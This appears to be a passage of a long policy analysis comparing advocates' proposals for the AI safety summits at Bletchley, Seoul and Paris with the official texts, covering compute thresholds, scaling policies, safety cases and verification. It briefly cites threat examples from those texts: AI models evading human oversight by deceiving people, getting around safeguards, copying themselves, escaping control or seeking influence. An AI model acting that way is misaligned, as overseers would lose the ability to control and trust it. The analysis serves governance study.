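The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, wrote shorter papers about the limits governments should set. For Seoul, Behrens, Janků and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Recommendations for the South Korea AI Safety Summit*, urged governments to regulate any model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP or more as high-risk and to ban its open-source release. The EU's AI Act already used that number, so ministers would have been endorsing an existing threshold.

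The open-source ban would have affected companies almost at once. In April 2024, *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You) reported that Falcon-180B had used the most training compute of any downloadable model, at 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Two months after the Seoul summit, Meta released Llama 3.1 405B for anyone to download. Epoch AI estimates that training it took ten times as much compute as Falcon, well over CFG's threshold.

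Behrens and colleagues also proposed banning "long-term planning agents" until developers could prove them safe. They meant systems that devise and carry out complex strategies and form internal goals their makers cannot see. They acknowledged that existing tests could not clearly document such goals. The ban would therefore have been very hard to apply, because nobody could reliably say which systems it covered. By the time of the Paris summit, companies were selling coding agents that worked through long plans, and CFG did not repeat the proposal.

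CFG's *AI risk thresholds*, written for Paris, asks governments to agree on interim risk thresholds that combine compute with dangerous capabilities, such as self-replication or helping to make biological agents. It gives no single compute figure, although a footnote mentions the American and European ones. It also asks governments to agree on definitions of terms like "frontier AI" and set up national regulators by the end of 2025. Its main argument is that aviation, nuclear power and food safety already have international thresholds, and that experts in radiology and food safety have set provisional limits before the data were complete.

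CFG quoted the Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which governments had accepted a role in identifying thresholds, and asked them to act on it. The Future of Life Institute used the pledges companies made in Seoul in a similar way. Both organisations therefore asked for less in Paris than they had at an earlier summit. They may have been adapting to a less receptive host, or building on promises that had not existed before.

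### Smaller requests

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, asked mainly for changes to the Bletchley programme. Its paper *The UK AI Safety Summit* (2023), published four weeks before the meeting, proposes a brief of up to four pages for delegates, demonstrations of dangerous capabilities and of how to test for them, and a panel on using compute to identify the models that need the closest oversight. Apollo had already sent these ideas to the British government's Frontier AI Taskforce. A host can grant such requests without consulting other governments, so they are much easier to fulfil than anything in a declaration.

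Apollo also wanted governments to commit to exploring common approaches to classifying risks, dividing responsibility among companies, and enforcing rules. It had an interest in the outcome, since governments that rely on evaluations need evaluators. It said the commitments would help organisations like itself focus their work.

*Gradient Institute policy recommendations for the AI Safety Summit* (Caetano and Simpson-Young, 2023), from an Australian research organisation, mainly asked for a working group to design a "lean" international body that would write minimum safety standards for frontier AI and certify that each country's rules met them. Caetano and Simpson-Young worried that the leading companies, which had helped to shape the summit, might steer it away from the companies' own liability for harm, so they wanted liability high on the agenda and independent experts and defenders of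 open-source AI in the working group.

Their wording is very close to Brakel's. Both papers call for a "post-summit working group with a mandate" and a blueprint for an international body, and both warn that a disaster could do to AI what Chernobyl did to nuclear power. One may have drawn on the other, or both on another source. A government that later set up such a group could have taken the idea from several places, so none of the papers would be good evidence of where it came from.

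The two papers for Bletchley that discuss ChatGPT also disagree about how dangerous it was. Caetano and Simpson-Young wrote that the public version of GPT-4 was neither capable nor dangerous enough to count as frontier AI. Miotti's treaty would have made the same model illegal.

### An article in *Science*

Academics can also time a journal article to a summit. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) first appeared online shortly before the Bletchley summit, and *Science* published the final version on 20 May 2024, the day before the Seoul summit opened. The University of Oxford promoted it as a message to the governments about to meet. Philip Torr, a co-author, said it was time to move from vague proposals to concrete commitments.

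The 25 authors include prominent AI researchers from North America, Europe and China, along with the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. They call their article a consensus paper, but also write that experts lack consensus on how extreme risks arise and how to manage them. The consensus is therefore among the authors and doesn't show that the field agrees.

Bengio and colleagues asked for more than most of the summit papers, but did not propose a FLOP limit. They wanted:

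- companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use;
- governments to register frontier systems, monitor supercomputer use and protect whistleblowers;
- outside auditors to have full access to a model from the start of its development;
- developers to show that their plans keep risks within acceptable limits;
- governments to be ready to license exceptionally capable systems, or halt their development, until protections exist.

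Strict requirements would take effect automatically when AI reached certain capabilities, and would relax if progress slowed. People who disagree about the speed of AI progress can therefore support the same rule, since those who expect slow progress also expect it to impose little burden. The rule depends on tests that can detect when a model has reached a given capability, and Bengio and colleagues say that current tests cannot reliably rule out dangerous capabilities.

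### Where the compute lines fall

A worked example gives a sense of how far apart the proposals are. Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. The rule of thumb for training compute gives:

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is more than six times Miotti's cap but 63% of CFG's threshold, so the model would be illegal under Miotti's proposal and outside the high-risk category under CFG's. Meta's Llama 3 70B, released in April 2024, is this size, and Epoch AI gives the same figure for it. It would have crossed 10²⁵ FLOP if Meta had trained it on about 24 trillion tokens.

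Draft treaties usually set lower compute thresholds than laws do. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) compared proposals made since 2023. The researcher Robert Trager and colleagues suggested regulating models above 10²⁴ FLOP, and the campaign group PauseAI suggested 10²⁵. A draft treaty by Tolga Bilge would let only a joint international laboratory train models above 10²³ FLOP and would ban all training above 2.5 × 10²⁵.

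The table below shows roughly how many models exceed each compute threshold. The counts for 10²³ and 10²⁵ FLOP date from mid-2025 and must be higher now. They come from Epoch AI's list of the largest models and its *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025).

| Line | Example | Consequence above it | Models above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ FLOP | Miotti's danger threshold | Developer must show safeguards | No count, but hundreds were above 10²² by 2024 |
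| 10²³ FLOP | Bilge's treaty | Only a joint laboratory may train the model | At least 324 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Miotti's cap | Forbidden outside MAGIC | No count, but more than at 10²⁵ and fewer than at 10²³ |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | CFG's Seoul briefing | High-risk, no open-source release | 33, and possibly 22 more |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | President Biden's executive order | Developer must report | About 30 by the start of 2027, on a 2025 projection |

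xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI placed above 10²⁶ FLOP. Its estimated training compute of 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP was 460 times what Miotti's cap would have allowed. In 2023 Miotti and Wasil could say that the cap affected very few developers, but it would now rule out much of the industry's work on large models.

### Objections to compute limits

*Algorithmic progress.* To keep blocking the same capability, a cap has to fall as fast as training becomes more efficient. Bengio and colleagues put that gain at 2.5 times a year, while Epoch AI reports estimates from 1.8 to 5.3 times. After three years, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to drop to:

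- 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP if efficiency grew by 1.8 times a year;
- 6.4 × 10²² FLOP at 2.5 times a year;
- 6.7 × 10²¹ FLOP at 5.3 times a year.

The highest result is about 25 times the lowest, so governments reviewing the cap could agree on the principle and still disagree widely on the number.

Advocates of thresholds have long recognised the problem and usually propose regular revision. Miotti's treaty requires an annual review, and other researchers cited by Scholefield and colleagues suggest one every couple of months. But they disagree about whether to raise or lower the threshold. Miotti would lower it. Epoch AI warns that a fixed threshold will soon cover hundreds of models, so regulators will need either more capacity or a higher threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, published by GovAI, forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028.

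CFG has recommended both lowering and raising the 10²⁵ threshold in the same document. Its original Seoul briefing says that the threshold must come down as algorithms and hardware improve. The web version, *Policy Recommendations for the South Korea AI Safety Summit*, keeps that sentence but adds a note at the top that the threshold should go up once models above it turn out to be safe. A government that wants to stop a particular dangerous capability should lower the threshold, while one that wants to concentrate on the newest, least understood models should raise it, so a single threshold can't serve both purposes for long.

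*Compute used after training.* A developer can improve a finished model by training it further or by letting it use more compute to work through each answer. Scholefield and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether a threshold should count this compute. Leaving it out matters because "reasoning" models get much of their ability this way. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's smaller reasoning models, such as o3-mini, probably took less than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so a threshold at that level would miss them.

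Miotti anticipated part of this objection. He recognises in his treaty that better prompting can make a system more dangerous without extra training, and gives this as a reason to revise the thresholds. The treaty also bans human-level AI regardless of compute and lets governments add rules about capabilities. These provisions make the treaty harder to evade but lose much of the simplicity that makes a compute cap attractive, because somebody has to decide what counts as human-level.

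Apollo took a more cautious view of compute from the start. It wanted governments to use compute to decide which models to test first, and warned that relying on it too heavily would let some risky models through. CFG's Paris paper, which combines compute and capabilities, is close to this position. So are Scholefield and colleagues, who regard compute as an imperfect but necessary first filter.

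*Verification.* Someone has to check that governments and companies keep to the limit. Miotti's treaty requires states to report the locations of their large concentrations of advanced chips and commits them to negotiate a procedure for independent inspections. Miotti and Wasil argue that verification is feasible because frontier training needs a lot of specialised hardware concentrated in a few places.

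The argument supports the cap much better than the danger threshold. Epoch AI gives the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, a common training chip, as about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and assumes that developers achieve between 20% and 60% of it. At 40%, a single H100 would reach the danger threshold of 10²¹ FLOP in about a month, a thousand would reach 10²⁴ in the same time, and ten thousand would reach 10²⁵. Inspectors could plausibly find most sites with a thousand H100s, but they could not realistically find every site with one.

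Scholefield and colleagues ranked ways to check compliance by feasibility. Customs records and financial intelligence came first, followed by satellite and infrared images, inspections, and mechanisms built into the chips, in that order. Cloud companies could also report how much compute each customer uses and refuse service to unlicensed developers. The chip mechanisms need more research and might require companies to modify or replace hardware they already own. The more feasible methods mostly reveal where the chips are, but a cap also requires inspectors to know what the chips are doing. A data centre serving millions of users may look much the same from above as one training a single model.

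Outsiders can't easily work out a model's training compute from its performance either. When a developer publishes too little to calculate the figure, Epoch AI estimates it from scores on standard tests. On models with known training compute, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate for Llama 3 70B was 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about three times the real figure, which wrongly put the model above CFG's threshold. A regulator would therefore need the developer's own records and a way to check them.

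Miotti's treaty also has a gap in its definitions. It counts only 32-bit floating point operations, whereas Epoch AI's calculations assume that large training runs use faster 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic. A developer could argue that such a run involved almost no FLOP under the treaty. One sentence would fix this, but the gap shows how much technical detail a binding limit would have to get right, and why ministers might prefer a declaration without a numerical limit.

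### Responsible scaling policies and the burden of proof

At Bletchley, the main alternative to a cap was the responsible scaling policy, an early name for a company's safety framework. Under such a policy, a company tests its models for dangerous capabilities as it scales up and promises extra safeguards if it finds them. Anthropic and ARC Evals, an organisation that tested AI models, had proposed such policies shortly before the summit, and the British government had put the subject on the programme.

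In *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil mainly object that these policies reverse the burden of proof. In other high-risk industries, a company has to show that its plans are safe before it goes ahead. Applicants for an American nuclear licence, for example, have to show that a reactor would raise cancer risks for people nearby by less than 0.1%. Under a scaling policy, development continues until a test finds a danger. Miotti and Wasil think this is a particularly bad rule for extinction risks, because the danger already exists by the time a test finds it.

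Miotti and Wasil also object that the company runs its own scaling policy, decides how much risk is acceptable, and may abandon the policy if it thinks a less careful competitor is getting ahead. They add that nobody has a complete list of dangerous capabilities to test for, or knows which safeguards would control a very advanced system. They also say that a scaling policy need not specify whether a company will pause when it finds a danger. This last criticism was too strong for Anthropic's first policy, which promised to pause scaling if the company could not meet its own safety requirements, although Anthropic would still have judged whether it had met them.

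Defenders of the policies saw them as a realistic way to get a pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, argued in October 2023 that a company is more likely to agree to stop at a defined point, until it meets stated conditions, than to stop immediately. Paul Christiano, whose Alignment Research Center included ARC Evals, wrote the same month that the policies made effective regulation more likely and gave outsiders something specific to criticise. He also thought a well-enforced global pause would reduce the risk further. He and Miotti thus disagreed largely about what was achievable and whether voluntary promises would help or delay a law.

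Bengio and colleagues combined ideas from both sides. They wanted companies to make detailed "if-then" commitments, naming the safety measures they would take if a model showed a particular dangerous capability. But they saw these commitments as a temporary measure until governments finished writing regulation, and wanted independent experts to scrutinise them. They agreed with Miotti on the burden of proof. Stuart Russell, a co-author, said in a University of Oxford announcement that the article called for strict government regulation instead of codes written by industry.

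They would shift the burden with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. A regulator decides what is acceptable and checks the argument. Bengio and colleagues note that a safety case is easier to make for a less capable system, because the developer can simply show that it can't do much harm. This is an advantage over the version in *Taking control*, which might require developers to show that they understand how a model reaches its conclusions. Miotti and Wasil admit that experts don't know how to provide such proof. Until they do, requiring it effectively bans every model above the danger threshold.

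But a safety case that rests on a model's inability to do harm relies on the same capability tests that Miotti and Wasil consider inadequate. Both sides would therefore run similar tests in the near term, and they disagree mainly about what a company should do when the results are unclear. A scaling policy lets the company continue, while a safety case requires it to wait. Because tests of dangerous capabilities often give unclear results, this default could matter more than the exact threshold.

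Others think that the burden of proof will in practice fall on those who want to stop development. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who wants tests that could persuade policymakers and the public that a model is too dangerous. One example would be a randomised trial of whether AI helps people without expertise to make a biological weapon. Such a trial would be stronger evidence than a biology exam, which a model can pass without being much use to an attacker. It would also take longer, and if the burden falls where Righetti expects, developers could continue in the meantime.

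### A conditional treaty

After the Paris summit, Scholefield and colleagues, two of whom worked at the Existential Risk Observatory, used their review to design a compromise treaty. Government AI safety institutes would examine models above a compute threshold during development, with access to their internal workings. Crossing the threshold would not automatically make a model illegal, but member states would have to pause the work if the institutes found the risk unacceptable. Accredited private auditors would check the company's security and management. The treaty gives no number for the threshold, which the institutes would set and revise.

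Unlike Miotti and Wasil, they do not exempt an international laboratory. Rival governments therefore don't have to trust one organisation with the most powerful systems, but there is also nowhere to do the research that MAGIC was meant to do above the cap.

The design relies heavily on the safety institutes. Scholefield and colleagues say that the treaty needs both the United States and China, yet they report that China had no official national institute at the time, only five organisations that together did similar work. They are also unclear about who bears the burden of proof. In one sentence, the institutes must be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which puts the burden on the developer. In the next, states pause development if the institutes determine that the risk is unacceptable, which puts the burden on the institutes. If the tests are inconclusive, development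 would stop under the first rule but could continue under the second.

Scholefield and colleagues doubt that governments are ready to sign. They think the public and policymakers may respond only to evidence of actual harm, so they recommend starting with measures that countries can adopt individually: reporting of AI incidents, audits of developers' security, and rules that make cloud companies identify their largest customers. None of these would limit how much compute a developer may use, although the customer records would make a later limit easier to enforce.

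## What the Bletchley and Seoul texts took up

The governments at Bletchley accepted much of the Future of Life Institute's description of the problem but hardly any of its remedies. In Seoul six months later, companies promised some of the measures the governments had left out, on terms each company would set for itself. Neither summit adopted a compute threshold or cap.

### The institute's draft and the official declaration

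Brakel published the institute's draft on 10 September 2023, more than seven weeks before the summit. The draft opens with three principles and proposes eleven actions for governments, counting each part of the proposed national strategies separately. The table below compares them with the declaration that the UK government published on 1 November, the only Bletchley text that all the participating governments endorsed.

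| The institute's draft | The Bletchley Declaration | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI could have catastrophic consequences, and reducing the risk must become a global priority | "Potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm"; understanding the risks is "especially urgent" | In full on the danger, weakened on the priority |
| Governments should regulate advanced AI carefully | Countries should "consider the importance" of "pro-innovation and proportionate" regulation | Weakened |
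| No country can contain the risks alone | Many risks are "inherently international" | In full |
| Meet again in six months, then every six months | "We look forward to meeting again in 2024" | Weakened |
| More public money for safety research | Support for an international research network, with no mention of money | Weakened |
| Standards, benchmarks and thresholds for dangerous capabilities | "Appropriate evaluation metrics", testing tools, and classifications of risk "where appropriate" | Weakened |
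| Mandatory independent audits before release | Developers have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing | Weakened |
| Monitoring of large concentrations of compute | Nothing | Absent |
| Protocols to stop anyone developing, deploying or stealing dangerous systems | Encouragement to be open about plans to "measure, monitor and mitigate" harmful capabilities | Weakened |
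| Limits on open-source release | Nothing | Absent |
| Better cybersecurity at leading companies | Cybersecurity appears only as an area of risk | Absent |
| Changes to liability law | Nothing | Absent |
| A working group to design a global agency | Cooperation through "existing international fora" | Absent |
| Companies share information with the British task force | "Increased transparency by private actors" | Weakened |

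Six of the eleven actions appear in a weaker form, and the other five are missing. Counting some of the six is generous, since a stricter reader could say that supporting a research network is unrelated to raising research budgets. The five omissions are less debatable. Most of the missing actions would have put specific duties on companies, and one would have started work on a new institution. The declaration refers five times to working through existing fora, which governments that did not want a new agency presumably found easier to accept.

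The institute did much better with its advice on running the summit. Brakel asked the hosts to invite Brazil, China, the EU, India, Japan and the United States, and all of them endorsed the declaration. He asked the hosts to keep autonomous weapons off the agenda, and military AI was not the main subject on either day. He suggested May 2024 for the next summit, and the Seoul summit opened on 21 May. He also wanted companies to submit their safety plans in advance. Officials encouraged them to publish their policies before the summit, according to the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, and seven did so on 27 October.

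A host can do most of this without asking other governments to agree to a text. Brakel had less success when he asked Britain to bring forward its own AI legislation. The summit's official record mentions only a forthcoming British response to a white paper.

The smaller group that met on the second day went further on testing than the declaration did. According to the UK government's statement of that session, ten countries, the EU and the companies present agreed that frontier models needed rigorous assessment before and after release. Governments recognised an "increasing role" in seeing that outside evaluations took place, and planned to invest in testing "depending on their circumstances". This was the closest Bletchley came to the mandatory audits in Brakel's roadmap, which would have prohibited the release of any model that failed one. The session's statement includes no consequence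 for failure, and China did not take part in the session.

### Proposals that stayed in the chair's records

The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) describes the outcome on testing more firmly, as an agreement to "state-led testing of the next generation of models before they are released". It also lists eight "more ambitious policies" for later summits to discuss. Multiple participants suggested that voluntary commitments would need a legal or regulatory footing "in due course". Another suggestion was that governments should sometimes presume a model dangerous until someone proves it safe, creating "gates" that a model must pass. The summary also records support for government testing early in a training run, but not who proposed it or how many agreed.

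The word "gates" recalls the third policy in *Taking control*, which Miotti and Wasil called "gating critical experiments". Their gate comes before training, but the chair's summary puts it before deployment. Under the summit version, a company could build a dangerous model and keep it in-house, where it might still be stolen or escape control.

The UK government's notes on the first day's eight roundtables also include some of what campaigners had asked for. Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, chaired a discussion whose participants wanted "non-removable off switches" and for the burden of proof to stay with AI vendors. Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, chaired one on how companies should scale up their models. Her group wanted better company safety policies "in months, not years", and thought governments would still need to regulate.

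Participants discussed other requests but made no recommendation on them. A roundtable chaired by Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences recognised that nobody can withdraw an open model after release, but it called only for an open discussion of the risks and benefits. Marietje Schaake's group wanted governments to clarify how existing liability rules apply to AI, which is less than the new rules Brakel and the Gradient Institute had sought. Licensing was a listed topic for the roundtable on national policy, but the published summary does not mention it.

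Compute barely appears in these records. The chair's summary mentions computing power as a cause of rapid progress and as a resource some countries lack access to, but neither passage treats it as something to limit. McLean's group remarked that "model size matters" when deciding whether to release a model openly. The remark gives no size, but it is about as close as any Bletchley text comes to a compute threshold.

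### The possible pause

The roundtable on losing control of AI, chaired by the Singaporean minister Josephine Teo, produced the strongest language about restriction. According to its summary, more substantive action "may be suitable" in the near term. The options included tighter limits on parts of frontier AI development, "or potentially even a pause", so that people could enjoy AI's existing benefits while safety research continued.

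A campaigner could reasonably quote this as evidence that an official meeting considered a pause, but it is poor evidence that any government wanted one. The summary is a chair's record, so it commits no government, not even the British one. Officials had discussed the points with the roundtable chairs, and the text does not identify anyone who supported a pause.

The wording is also very cautious, with no length given for a pause and no indication of which aspects of development would stop. According to the next point, the usefulness of any restriction depends on whether governments can prevent "bad actors" from getting around it. Earlier in the same summary, the group concluded that current models posed no existential risk, but it lacked the evidence to rule out such a risk from future models.

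The chair's summary of the whole summit does not include the pause among the eight more ambitious policies, although it does include an off-switch in critical infrastructure and election interference. The pause was discussed and recorded in a set of notes, but the host did not carry it forward to the Seoul or Paris summits.

### Bletchley on the campaigners' scale

The Bletchley summit fell short of the conditions that Miotti and Wasil had set in advance for an adequate result. The declaration refers to catastrophic harm but not to extinction. It contains no limit on scaling, and only unsigned records include the principle of proving safety first. The governments agreed to keep cooperating, but mainly through existing institutions.

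The result was still a little better than what Miotti and Wasil describe as failure, in which governments cannot agree even on common principles. China and the United States endorsed the same account of why frontier AI could be dangerous. But Miotti and Wasil's scale measures action against extinction risk, so a shared account of the danger rates low on it.

Other observers judged the summit by easier standards. Fortune (2023) found few firm commitments in the declaration but thought this was to be expected from a first compromise between rivals. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On the UK Summit*, regretted that the text neglected existential risk but counted the summit as a success because it led to two more. He also saw real substance in the companies' safety policies, whereas Miotti and Wasil regarded such policies as the wrong answer and a diversion.

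### What companies promised in Seoul

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced on 21 May 2024, turned that approach into a common pledge. Nine of the sixteen original signatories were American: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, IBM, Inflection AI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. The UK government had added more organisations by 7 February 2025, bringing the total to twenty.

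The UK government's text commits each company to a procedure:

1. Set thresholds at which the severe risks from a model would be intolerable unless safeguards reduced them.
2. Assess the risks throughout the model's life, including before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
3. Apply safeguards to keep the risks within the thresholds.
4. Continue only if the company judges that the remaining risk will stay below the thresholds.

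Each company that signed promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguards could reduce its risk enough. Each also promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France.

On paper this promise is strict, because it covers development as well as release and requires the company to stop if the risk remaining after safeguards is not below a threshold. Its weakness is that the company both estimates that risk and chooses the threshold. The company may also change its approach later, as long as it publicly explains why.

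The text gives governments a limited role. Companies should define thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate". They must explain how outsiders take part in assessing their models "if at all", so a company could in principle comply by stating that no outsiders are involved. It should also be possible to assess whether a company has breached its thresholds, but the text does not specify who would do so. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) later found commitments too vague to show whether companies had kept them.

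The pledge restored some of what the Bletchley Declaration had left out. Brakel's draft proposed thresholds for dangerous capabilities, protocols to prevent dangerous development, and better cybersecurity. All three have counterparts in the Seoul commitments, where the cybersecurity measure is a promise to invest in protecting unreleased models from hackers and insiders. But Brakel had wanted them in national strategies, with independent audits, while in Seoul companies agreed to them voluntarily.

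Leaders of ten countries and the EU did little to strengthen the pledge. In the Seoul Declaration, they recognise that frontier developers have a "particular responsibility" but only "note" the commitments. They went further on cooperation between safety institutes, and their separate statement of intent sets out an ambition to build an international network for AI safety research.

### The ministers' language on thresholds

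The next day, ministers from 27 countries and an EU representative accepted a role for governments in setting thresholds. In the Ministerial Statement, reproduced by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, they planned to work with companies, civil society and academics to identify the point at which a frontier model's risks would be severe without safeguards. They hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit.

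The statement gives examples of what could cross such a threshold. One is a model that can meaningfully help non-state groups develop, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons. Another is a model that can evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people, getting around its safeguards, or copying itself without permission. These examples are much more specific than anything in the Bletchley Declaration, and they cover dangers that campaigners had warned about.

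The ministers' statement commits countries to less than the publicity suggested. The UK government announced in a press release that countries had agreed for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds, and *Seoul AI Summit Spurs Safety Agreements* reported much the same. In the statement, the ministers only "plan to collaborate" on identifying thresholds, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration", a commitment that a government could claim to have met by attending one workshop.

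Brazil, China and Ireland had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but did not sign the Ministerial Statement. Mexico and New Zealand, which had not endorsed the declaration, signed the statement. Ireland's absence probably matters little because the EU signed, but China's matters a great deal. China has its own frontier developers, and a threshold that binds only their competitors would be hard to defend. One Chinese company, Zhipu.ai, did sign the company pledge in Seoul.

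The Seoul texts contain weaker versions of some of the ambitious policies discussed at Bletchley. Participants at Bletchley had discussed putting voluntary commitments on a legal footing, and in Seoul ministers recognised their "role to establish frameworks" for managing frontier risks. The Bletchley participants had also discussed government tests during training, but the Seoul texts have companies run assessments as they see fit. Neither the pledge nor the Ministerial Statement makes a recommendation on restricting open-source models, which had also been debated at Bletchley.

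### Risk thresholds in place of compute thresholds

Before Seoul, the Centre for Future Generations had urged governments to treat every model trained on 10²⁵ FLOP or more as high-risk. It pointed out that the Bletchley signatories had not agreed on criteria for identifying high-risk systems. The Seoul texts contain such criteria but do not include compute among them.

| | The Centre's compute threshold | The company thresholds | The ministers' thresholds |
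|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets it | Governments | Each company, with outside input | Governments, working with companies and others |
| What it measures | Compute used in training | Capabilities, estimated risk, safeguards or the setting in which people use the model | The severity of risk, judged on similar grounds |
| What happens above it | Regulation as a high-risk model | More safeguards, or a stop if these fail | Nothing specified |
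| Position after Seoul | Not adopted | Due by the Paris summit | Proposals hoped for by the Paris summit |

Both official lists of criteria end with "other relevant risk factors", so a company or government could still use compute as a criterion, but it would have to add that measure itself. The Ministerial Statement mentions chips only in a passage on energy use, where ministers encourage low-power ones. It also promises small firms and researchers easier access to "AI-related resources".

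Ministers could have copied a compute threshold from President Biden's executive order or the EU's AI Act. The two thresholds came with different duties, so choosing one might have meant siding with the US or the EU. Companies may also have resisted a threshold, or officials may have shared the common doubts about compute as a measure of danger. The Seoul texts don't show which of these reasons explains why ministers didn't set one.

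A compute threshold can miss small dangerous models and needs revision as training becomes more efficient. The change to a risk threshold avoids both problems, but a risk threshold is harder to check than a FLOP count, because people have to agree on which tests to run and how to read unclear results. In Seoul, companies got to decide both first. Governments kept the option of setting their own thresholds but put off doing so.

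The substitution happened only in the summit texts. The American compute threshold stayed in force until January 2025, and the EU's AI Act, which has its own threshold, entered into force in August 2024, less than three months after the summit. Compute therefore remained in use in AI policy after the summit, and the summit texts are not evidence that ministers opposed it at home.

### How much a match proves

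Comparing texts shows what governments left out better than it shows why they put something in. If a declaration has no clause on compute monitoring, the proposal for one failed at that level. But an official sentence can resemble an advocate's for reasons other than the advocate's influence.

Vague wording makes it easy to match a summit text to a proposal it did not take up. The Bletchley Declaration uses "appropriate" nine times, counting "context-appropriate". It calls for safety through testing, evaluations and "other appropriate measures", a phrase that rules out almost nothing, so a supporter of licences, audits or even a compute cap could claim that it covers their proposal. A match means more when the sentence rules something out, as the one on catastrophic harm does. A government that thought frontier AI harmless could not honestly endorse that sentence.

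The dates also make some of the institute's apparent successes less convincing. The British government published its five objectives for the summit on 4 September 2023, six days before Brakel's paper appeared. The institute's first aim, a common understanding of how severe and urgent the risks from frontier AI were, closely resembles the government's first objective, a shared understanding of those risks and the need for action. If either borrowed from the other, it was probably the institute.

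Companies had likewise promised in June to give the British task force early access to their models. *On the UK Summit* reproduces a statement in which the task force's chairman, Ian Hogarth, recalled that promise. When Brakel asked governments in September to encourage information-sharing with the task force, he was supporting something already under way. Bletchley's testing arrangements may have come more from the June promise than from any policy paper.

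A leaked draft of the declaration narrows the possibilities further. Bloomberg's reporters saw a version dated 16 October, and officials aimed to settle the wording by the 25th. *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) quoted enough of the draft to compare it with the final text.

| Draft of 16 October | Final declaration |
|---|---|
| Harm from "the most dangerous capabilities" of AI models | Harm from "the most significant capabilities" |
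| AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "Unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
| "Clear evaluation metrics" | "Appropriate evaluation metrics" |
| AI "must be" safe and human-centric | AI "should be" safe and human-centric |

Four of the quoted passages in the draft contain the word "dangerous", but the final declaration doesn't use it. The largest change removed the idea that an AI system might seek influence for itself, which was central to what the campaigners feared. These changes softened the text in its last two weeks. The published versions don't show who was responsible, and it could have been several governments.

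The word "catastrophic" was already in the October draft and stayed in the final text, so nobody who wrote to the organisers after 16 October can have introduced it. Brakel's paper came early enough to have influenced the wording, but many other people used the word that year, including the British officials' own advisers and critics. The origin of the six-month interval between summits is similarly uncertain. Brakel, Miotti and Wasil all wanted one, and a person familiar with the talks told Bloomberg in October that the British government was aiming for meetings every six months.

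Milligan and Deutsch also reported that the European Commission was pushing for a process of international cooperation on frontier AI and wanted any common approach to fit the EU's own legislation. The final declaration includes a promise to cooperate and twice allows for differences in "applicable legal frameworks". It matches the Commission's aims at least as closely as it matches any advocate's paper, and the Commission took part in the negotiation. But other governments with their own rules could have asked for the same wording, so even this match does not prove that the Commission influenced the text.

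The company pledge made at Seoul probably drew on a procedure that the UK government described in October 2023. Companies would set risk thresholds in advance, attach safeguards to each, and prepare to pause development or deployment if the safeguards were not in place. The Seoul commitments follow the same sequence. The procedure was the first of nine practices the government described, and six of the others built on promises that leading companies had made that July.

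Companies had also published similar policies. METR, formerly ARC Evals, found the elements of the Seoul commitments in the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. METR had helped develop this kind of policy, so it had an interest in presenting it as a shared standard, but readers can check the frameworks themselves. Anthropic's dates from September 2023, eight months before the pledge. The governments in Seoul seem to have extended an existing practice to more companies and given it a deadline, which is an achievement, although some of the companies had designed the practice.

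The compute proposals had less to build on, and some also came late. *Taking control* appeared in October 2023, when the draft declaration was already circulating, so its failure to influence the text is weak evidence of how ministers would have judged a cap with more notice. Brakel's request to monitor large concentrations of compute came five weeks before the date of the leaked draft, but it does not appear in the quoted passages or the final declaration. Bloomberg published only extracts of the draft, so officials could have included a clause on compute and later removed it, or left it out from the start.

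## Testimony and records on who set the Bletchley agenda

Comparing drafts cannot explain why Britain held a summit on extreme risk. At the end of March 2023, the government thought it was too early to regulate the models behind ChatGPT. It changed its mind within about ten weeks, announcing a global summit on AI safety in early June. Official statements, testimony to Parliament, press investigations and participants' recollections all cover this period, but they conflict on whether the idea came from the prime minister or from the companies.

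### From the white paper to the announcement

The fullest history is *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), published by the Centre for the Governance of AI. Markus Anderljung took part in the debate it covers, as lead author of the July 2023 paper that made the case for regulating frontier AI.

The March white paper proposed regulating the uses of AI rather than the technology itself. It acknowledged that models like ChatGPT might not fit this approach but called specific rules for them "premature". The government then put £100 million into a Foundation Model Taskforce, whose first job was to build British capability and spread the use of safe and reliable models.

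The ideas of holding a British AI summit and working on catastrophic risks were available years before anyone in power wanted them, as Kingdon would expect. A House of Lords committee had suggested that London host a global summit on the ethical use of AI by the end of 2019. The government's 2021 AI strategy put growth first, but a section at the end proposed future work on catastrophic risks.

| Date in 2023 | Event |
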